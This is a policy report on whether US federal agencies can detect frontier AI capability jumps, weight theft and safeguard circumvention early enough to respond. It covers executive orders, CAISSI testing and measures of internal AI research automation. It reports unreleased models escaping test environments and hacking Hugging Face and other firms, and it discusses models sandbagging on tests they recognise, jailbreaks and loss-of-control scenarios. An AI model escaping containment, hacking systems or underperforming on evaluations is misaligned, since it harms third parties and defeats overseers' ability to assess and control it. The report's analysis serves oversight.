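# Can US federal agencies detect AI capability jumps, model-weight theft and misuse early enough to respond?

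## The three events, the agencies involved, and what counts as early enough

American companies build many of the world's most capable AI systems, and the federal government learns about those systems largely from the companies. Three events involving such systems are plausible enough to plan for and could call for a federal response within days or even hours: a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, the theft of a powerful system, and the defeat of the protections on a publicly available system. Whether agencies could respond in time depends on who notices the event and how long the news takes to reach someone with the power to act.

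The US government funded and helped develop many earlier strategic technologies, so it knew them directly. By contrast, CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, in 2025 described frontier AI development as relatively opaque to the government, with the critical information held inside private companies.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, released or not. To train one, a company runs thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

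Most people use frontier models as hosted models, which run on the provider's computers and are accessed over the internet. The provider can see what users ask and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model without the developer seeing what they do with it. The 2026 assessments listed by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, include two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

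Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They do not remove the underlying ability. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the knowledge, and someone with the weights can retrain the model to answer. Companies also use models internally, often before release or without any release. This internal deployment means a powerful model can be in heavy use before anyone outside the company has tried it.

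### The three events

A capability jump happens when, for example, a company discovers one week that its newest model, which only its own engineers use, can break into well-defended computer networks. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of its models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models and data. The incident started in a developer's test environment, where the developer's own staff are best placed to see it.

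In a weight theft, an employee with access to the weight files might copy them, over several nights, to a server that a foreign intelligence service controls. Theft differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model and so copies some of its abilities without touching the weights. In September 2026, three federal agencies jointly warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

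An example of safeguard circumvention is a method, posted online, that makes a popular model answer questions about biological weapons that it refused the day before. The provider of a hosted model can try to block the method the same day, but nobody can block it on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### A framework from 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to such emergencies. They used scenario analysis, a method planners use for wars and disasters whose timing nobody can predict. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government might detect the threat and respond to it, and looked for gaps. The scenarios rest on some contested assumptions, including that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research, and that developers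 may fail to control the goals of the systems they build. The researchers required only that these assumptions be plausible.

Wasil and colleagues' capability scenario is about loss of control. A company's previous model had sped up its research two- or threefold, and early estimates suggest the new one speeds it up tenfold. The safety team asks to slow down, but the leadership refuses because it is afraid of less careful rivals. Within "a few days to a few months" the system far surpasses top human scientists and the company can no longer control it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues thought the government could catch the signs early through monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, alongside government evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do),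 company reports, whistleblowers and monitoring of public sources. They thought that within 48 hours of a warning, the government should halt development of the model, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

In the theft scenario, a developer has paused work on an equally powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The third scenario concerns only an open-weight model. Tests show it has dangerous biological capabilities, but its safeguards seem to hold, so the executives overrule their worried scientists and publish the model. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards.

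From these stories the authors drew a chain with three links. Detection means that officials receive information about the threat. Escalation means that they recognise it as a threat and pass it to senior officials. Response means that those officials can intervene in time and to some effect. Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at every link:

- A company that noticed a dangerous ability midway through development, outside any formal safety test, had no duty to tell the government.
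- A junior official who did hear of it might not know where to send the report, and a senior one might not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is a security matter at all.
- Officials who were convinced would have had few plans to reach for, and theft would already have removed many of their options.

They proposed remedies including a hotline with trained staff, inspectors stationed at the companies (as nuclear regulators have at power plants), regular drills, and an office dedicated to AI emergencies.

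Stories like these can reveal a gap even when people disagree about the odds of disaster, which is the method's main attraction. They cannot show how large the gap is, because the authors chose the durations in the stories rather than measuring them. The paper does not establish how long a federal decision would take.

The paper also reflects policy in 2024 and assumes that the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 apply. Those rules required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Wasil and colleagues called the rules a useful first step and wanted stronger ones. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 now governs federal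 access to frontier models and relies on companies to volunteer.

Planning for the response has moved the other way. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to the government's existing incident-response doctrine, according to Raunak and Cihon's slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026). In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and the ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". However, the guidance deals only with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and it treats an action that an attacker induced as instructed. That definition excludes an engineer who smuggles out weights and a user who persuades a model to bypass its safeguards.

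### Which agency does what

Several of the names below are new because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In federal usage the term now covers all AI, although AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

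The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and industry's main point of contact in the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence service, is responsible for classified testing. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

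The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and hospital systems defend theirs. The FBI investigates computer intrusions, economic espionage and terrorism, so it would handle the theft of a model or an attempt to make a bioweapon. It also joined the NSA and CISA in the September warning about distillation. The June order put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate the repairs. A jump in AI hacking ability would do its first damage through such flaws.

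The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips, which gives it information about who can run large models abroad. CSET suggested that the bureau or CAISI could also receive sensitive reports from AI companies and whistleblowers. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the spy agencies, which are the most likely to hear of a foreign plan to steal a model. The current director, Jay Clayton, has also held the White House's AI portfolio since October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

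Clayton also leads the SI Force, the White House body for AI policy. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), and the force reports to the president, who would make the largest decisions, and to his chief of staff. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its announced duties as coordinating the effort to keep America in the lead and consulting companies, consumer groups and churches. They do not include emergency response. CSET had thought the Department of Homeland Security was the natural lead for AI emergencies, because it already coordinates the agencies responsible for each sector of critical infrastructure.

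### What counts as early enough

Detection is early enough if the time from the event to irreversible harm is longer than all the delays on the way to stopping it:

time to irreversible harm > detecting + notifying + deciding + acting

Detecting is the delay until somebody, usually at a company, realises what is happening. Notifying is the delay from then until a federal official knows. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls this step incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, and distinguishes it from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. Deciding includes escalation, which means passing the warning up to someone with authority. Acting is the time it takes to carry out the decision.

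The warning time is the time between officials learning of an event and the point after which its harm cannot be prevented. It equals the time available minus the first two delays. The last two delays make up the response time. Detection counts as early enough if the warning time is longer than the response time.

In a hypothetical case, a thief starts copying a model's weights, which will take 60 hours. The company's security team detects and confirms the theft after 20 hours. Lawyers and executives take another 14 hours to call the FBI, which leaves officials a warning time of 26 hours. Officials need 18 hours to reach a decision and 3 more to have the connection cut, a response time of 21 hours. They therefore stop the copy 5 hours before it finishes. If the lawyers had delayed the call by another 8 hours, the copy would have finished 3 hours before the connection was cut.

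An hour lost to legal review delays the response as much as an hour lost to a weak alarm, so better sensors alone may not make a slow system fast enough. And if the security team can cut the connection itself at hour 23, neither the phone call nor the federal decision affects the outcome. Adding up the delays oversimplifies in some respects. Officials can save time by preparing while a company is still confirming an alarm, and a more sensitive alarm goes off falsely more often, which makes the people who receive it slower to believe it. The detection delay can even be negative, if agencies discover a planned theft before it happens. Wasil and colleagues wanted intelligence agencies to look for a foreign state's intention to steal a model because, although a theft is easier to detect once it has happened, the knowledge is less useful by then.

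The time to irreversible harm is the hardest term to determine, because harm becomes irreversible at a different point in each event. Theft becomes irreversible once the thief has a complete copy of the weights, because officials cannot take it back. They may still be able to slow the thief down, for instance by keeping advanced chips out of reach.

For an open-weight model, the point of no return is publication, which can come long before anyone knows there is an emergency. In the 2024 scenario, someone finds a way around the safeguards within a few months of release. By then, however fast the agencies move, they can only strengthen other defences, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A useful warning has to come before the developer publishes. The US government may have no say in the decision to publish if the developer is abroad, as Z.ai was when it released GLM-5.2 in June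 2026. With a hosted model, the provider can repair a filter or close an account, and the government can have the model taken offline. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The harm from a hosted model becomes irreversible only once a user has obtained the dangerous help.

Capability growth has no such moment, because abilities rise from one model to the next and within a single model's development. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Somebody therefore has to choose where to draw the line, as with the NSA director's classified threshold or the "red-lines"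 that Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to agree on in advance. Their scenario shows how much the choice matters. A government that needs two weeks to respond has time to spare if the loss of control takes a few months, but it is too late if the loss takes a few days, even if it finds out on the first day.

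## Federal testing of AI models before release

The government can detect a capability jump most directly by obtaining the model and testing it. CAISI has done this since the Biden administration, and Executive Order 14409 added classified cyber tests under the NSA. Neither gives the testers power to hold back a release.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on June 2. In section 3, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a procedure with five steps:

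1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for advanced hacking ability, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to know whether its model counts can ask, even while the model is still in development.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
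4. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under another clause, none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore skip every step that involves it, or offer the government three days instead of 30.

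Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. News accounts often describe them as running up to the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2, about two months before the public's.

The countdown doesn't cover internal deployment, because a company that plans no outside release has no date to count back from, even if hundreds of its engineers use the model every day. The company could still approach the NSA under the second step, but it isn't required to. The capability scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 began with a model used only inside the company.

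The May draft of the order, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduced in full, would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days instead of 30. Its testing provisions otherwise match the final order almost word for word. Trump called off the signing on May 21 over concerns that the order could shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that federal reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had pressed him to sign. Trump signed the final order twelve days after calling off the first signing.

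The agencies' deadline was August 1. On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that staff went through it on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Only participating companies will see the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on September 10.

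The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret. It does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover confidentiality, protection against insider threats, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. Outsiders do not know whether a foreign government can be one of those partners. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) notes that the official did not explain which metrics the agencies will use or how they will report results.

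### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluator first needs a set of tasks. For hacking, these might be a hundred practice networks with planted weaknesses. For chemistry, they might be written questions, as in DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI and released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Most are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one.

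Scale kept the test questions private. A model trained on a test's questions can score well from memory, and Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need their own tests for this reason. The problem is real, though Scale has a commercial interest in the argument because it builds evaluations.

The evaluator then decides which tools the model may use. A model can only write text on its own, but it can work through a long intrusion if it has a command line, a web browser, a place to keep notes and a program that feeds its mistakes back to it. Engineers call this software scaffolding. The evaluator also limits the model's time, computing power and number of attempts.

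Test results alone can mislead, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work. Even when a task has a clear finish, such as a hidden password that the model either retrieves or doesn't, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it found a solution by blind trial and error, or failed only because the question was faulty.

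Chance also affects test scores. If a model gets about half of 600 questions right, its score has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600). On 50 long hacking exercises, the standard error would be about 7 points, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Setting that threshold is a matter of judgement, because there is no formula for determining whether a model that solved 60 of 100 practice networks could shut down a real hospital.

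DualChem, a test Scale ran on about 30 frontier models, illustrates the difficulty. Models generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%, a gap far too wide to be chance. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such pattern. These results can help people design safeguards, but they do not show whether an untrained person could use the answers to make a weapon.

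Evaluators measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. In a typical study, one group of novices attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it with only ordinary sources such as the internet. On November 24, 2026, NIST published a first draft of guidance on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for comments by February 22. Uplift studies test a model's effect on people more directly than quizzes do, but they need volunteers, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory, so a careful one could easily take longer than a 30-day window.

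### What CAISSI tests, and with what means

Five companies had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024 and have since updated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5. Meta, which attended the August meeting at the White House, was not among the five.

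The agreements go further than the order by letting CAISI test models after release as well as before. Staff from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. With full safeguards, a model's refusal could hide an ability it still has.

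CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, some of them on advanced models that the public had not seen. Because the total counts evaluations rather than models, it gives little indication of how thoroughly CAISI tested each model. Later that month the Commerce Department's page about the three new agreements disappeared. Reuters got no explanation from the department or the White House, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

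Published figures for CAISSI's budget differ because some include a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal program for upgrading government technology. Congress gave CAISSI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) had already announced the loan, which was for $10 million. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million a year and brings the 2026 figure to $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also uses $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leaves out the loan and puts the allocation at $10 million a year.

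| Annual amount | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | ABC News |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Level in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | Transformer |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of all the readiness work in the AI Action Plan | IFP |
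| $100 million | Level in the draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for extra computing or outside contracts. IFP's minimal version of CAISSI would cost $26 million and run basic tests on new American and foreign models. The administration's 2027 request is close to that amount, but officials prepared it before the spring's jump in AI hacking ability.

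Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press reports that its budget is eight times CAISI's. Transformer uses a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press uses $10 million, so both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

The difference may show in the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Transformer noted that they list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported findings privately, so the lists may undercount its work. Transformer also reports that many people consider CAISSI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow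 human intentions.

### Leadership, publication and control in 2026

CAISI had two directors in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the beginning, and the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. In early November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

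The second change concerned publication. About a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISSI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's account, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISSI was already doing. CAISSI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

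Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter that published findings help American researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the halt and the changes of director.

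The halt was not total. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that CAISSI and the British institute carried out in July and NIST posted on its website. DualChem and the uplift draft, both about methods, came out in the autumn. But none of these is a substitute for public findings from CAISSI on an American model.

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a White House official's explanation to The Information, a technology news site, that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the staff had been asked to report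 informally to a White House office.

Transformer found that CAISI had tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June, but its results appeared to have had little influence on the decision. Testers who report directly to the White House might at least be heard, and perhaps get more money. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury an awkward finding. Because the reports are unpublished, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the testers were being heard or their findings were being softened or buried.

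### What a test can miss

A test result is more convincing when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a practice network is clearly able to do so, but a failure shows only that the model did not manage it with the tools and time it was given. The model may have had the ability without the test bringing it out, which evaluators call under-elicitation.

A test can greatly understate a model's capabilities just by allowing too few attempts. If a model breaks into a given network on one try in ten, an evaluator who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting in at least once. Attackers can often keep trying unless a failed attempt alerts the defender, so a fair test of danger has to allow many tries. That takes more computing power, which a small agency has to ration.

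Scaffolding makes a similar difference, and IFP argues that scores increasingly depend on it. To find a model's best performance, testers have to experiment with different set-ups instead of running a fixed test once. Company engineers, who know their own models well, help CAISSI do this. Outsiders cannot check how much federal testers experiment, or how far it raises scores, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISSI's reports are on hold.

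Better tools can also become available after the test. If an intrusion takes ten consecutive steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole intrusion about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Software that corrects the model's errors and raises the success rate for each step to 95% would raise the overall rate to about 60%, without any change to the weights or announcement of a new model. CAISI's agreements allow retesting after release, but the order's 30 days end before release and its text does not provide for retesting.

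A harder problem is that a capable model may recognise a test, because practice networks tend to be tidy, with odd names and no real users. It might then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately score below its true ability. Reading its written reasoning can reveal this, if the reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer. More realistic tasks also help, but the more closely a test resembles a live network, the more damage the model can do if it gets out of the test environment.

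In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Rozen reported. OpenAI had made a similar admission about Hugging Face shortly before. Breaking into a company that has nothing to do with the test is better evidence of ability than any score. But these break-ins came to light as accidents, and the AI developers themselves disclosed them. Testers who check only whether a model gets the right answer can miss a capability that it uses on something else.

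Under the order, a model becomes "covered" only through its cyber abilities. One that could help a novice obtain a pathogen, or speed up AI research tenfold, would not qualify if its hacking abilities were unremarkable. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so a cyber threshold may catch some of these cases. The threshold is unreliable for specialised models, such as those biologists use to design proteins. CAISI's biological and chemical testing fills part of the gap, on a budget smaller than IFP's minimum.

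### The dispute over secrecy and voluntary access

The administration opposes compulsory testing, arguing that the United States leads China in AI and that a federal review would slow the companies responsible for the lead. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House social media post stating that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Supporters of this position can also point out that five companies agreed to testing without any legal duty and handed over unreleased models, often with the safeguards off. Forlini reported that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before the model's release in July. Companies might share less with a regulator that could block their products.

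A voluntary system is weak because it depends most on the companies least inclined to join it. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Declining may still have consequences, since the government used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market. That gives other companies a reason to cooperate before a launch, but much less reason to disclose a model they do not plan to launch.

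Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests and thresholds than for the framework. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would no longer reliably measure hacking ability. A public threshold would show foreign governments which abilities American officials fear. Neither argument applies to the framework, which sets rules for confidentiality and for choosing partners and need not include any test questions. The White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

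Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the leaked details of the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

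The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. If a flaw in the benchmark made models look weaker than they are, the agency would have to notice its own error, and the companies that benefited would have little reason to report it.

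Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a bank or utility could tell whether it qualified for early access.

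The proposal would deal with honest error better than with political pressure. The research centres do not depend on AI companies, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and they already work with the agencies whose tests they would check. The Federation of American Scientists also accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. Having the assessor check the benchmark and threshold in advance could avoid much of the delay. If it also had to review every model, each review would use up part of the 30 days.

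## Progress inside AI companies before a model is released

Federal testing depends on developers offering their models, so agencies may never test a model that only a company's own engineers use, even if it is the most capable system in the country.

Companies don't routinely publish how long they use a model before releasing it, so there is no general figure, but one case gives a minimum. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately warning senior officials on March 29, 2026 that an unreleased model called Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, dates Anthropic's announcement of the model to April 7. Some officials therefore had at least nine days' notice, because Anthropic chose to warn them. Its staff may already have been using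 the model for weeks or months by the time of the warning.

AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July, unreleased OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's servers. According to IFP, they had first taken over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

The company sees what its models do at work much more closely than federal officials do. At Anthropic, one automated monitor checks the actions that AI agents are about to take. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that in August 2026 this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. A worrying new ability might show up first in those transcripts, which federal officials don't see.

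### Why faster research means less warning

To build a better model, people think of experiments, write the code, run it on chips and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of each step. If they speed up the work, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the work.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to get from one generation of models to the next, and the government needs 3 months to test a model, agree on what the results mean and prepare. Officials would finish 9 months before the next generation arrives. If the company doubled its speed, they would have 3 months to spare, and if it quadrupled its speed, they would have none.

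Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate AI research by 2028. In the most worrying cases IFP considers, capability jumps as large as Mythos come every week or every day. But its researchers also think full automation might only sustain the current trend, because useful data could run short, or progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

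Officials who can't test an internal model could still track measures that tend to rise as AI does more of the research. Companies and outside researchers have proposed several, but each can be misleading.

### Task length, AI-led work and code

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, however, so the increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 13-fold.

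The interval is wide because the best models now complete almost everything in METR's test set. The set contains few very long tasks, and for many of those the researchers estimated how long a person would take instead of measuring it. The measure has therefore become least precise for the most capable models, which officials would most want to know about.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its AI research and development is automated. On September 17, 2026, it announced that Claude had "led" 26% of that work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been below 1% in February. The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on how it oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

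To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. IT之家 reports that none of the work reached AL5 and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

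The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating Claude. Asking staff instead also has problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude led used to take 26% of the staff's time. If Claude now did that work instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

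Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. In a simple model where coding and all other work matter equally and only coding grows, research output would rise about 2.8 times (the square root of 8). Kwa found a more than twofold gain from coding agents in every model he tried, assuming the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

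That assumption may well be wrong, because AI can produce long-winded code at almost no cost. People also give AI jobs they would not have bothered to do before. METR (2026) therefore distinguished speed from value when it surveyed people about their use of AI. For example, an engineer might build ten dashboards in a day when the company needed only one, so the gain in speed would be much larger than the gain in value.

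### Getting more out of each experiment

Fast coding helps little if researchers choose the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and hardening a model against hostile prompts. The model being tested designs the experiments, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs them, and the tested model interprets the results. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

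Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing used in that attempt to reach a given score, divided by the computing the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 chip-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

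Of the 20 models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration on a second measure, which compares only final scores and ignores how much computing a model used. On that measure, they found a doubling every 14.6 months. Recent models get to a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but their final answers have been improving at the same pace as before.

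The problems also suit AI systems better than most frontier research does, because they come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions had none either.

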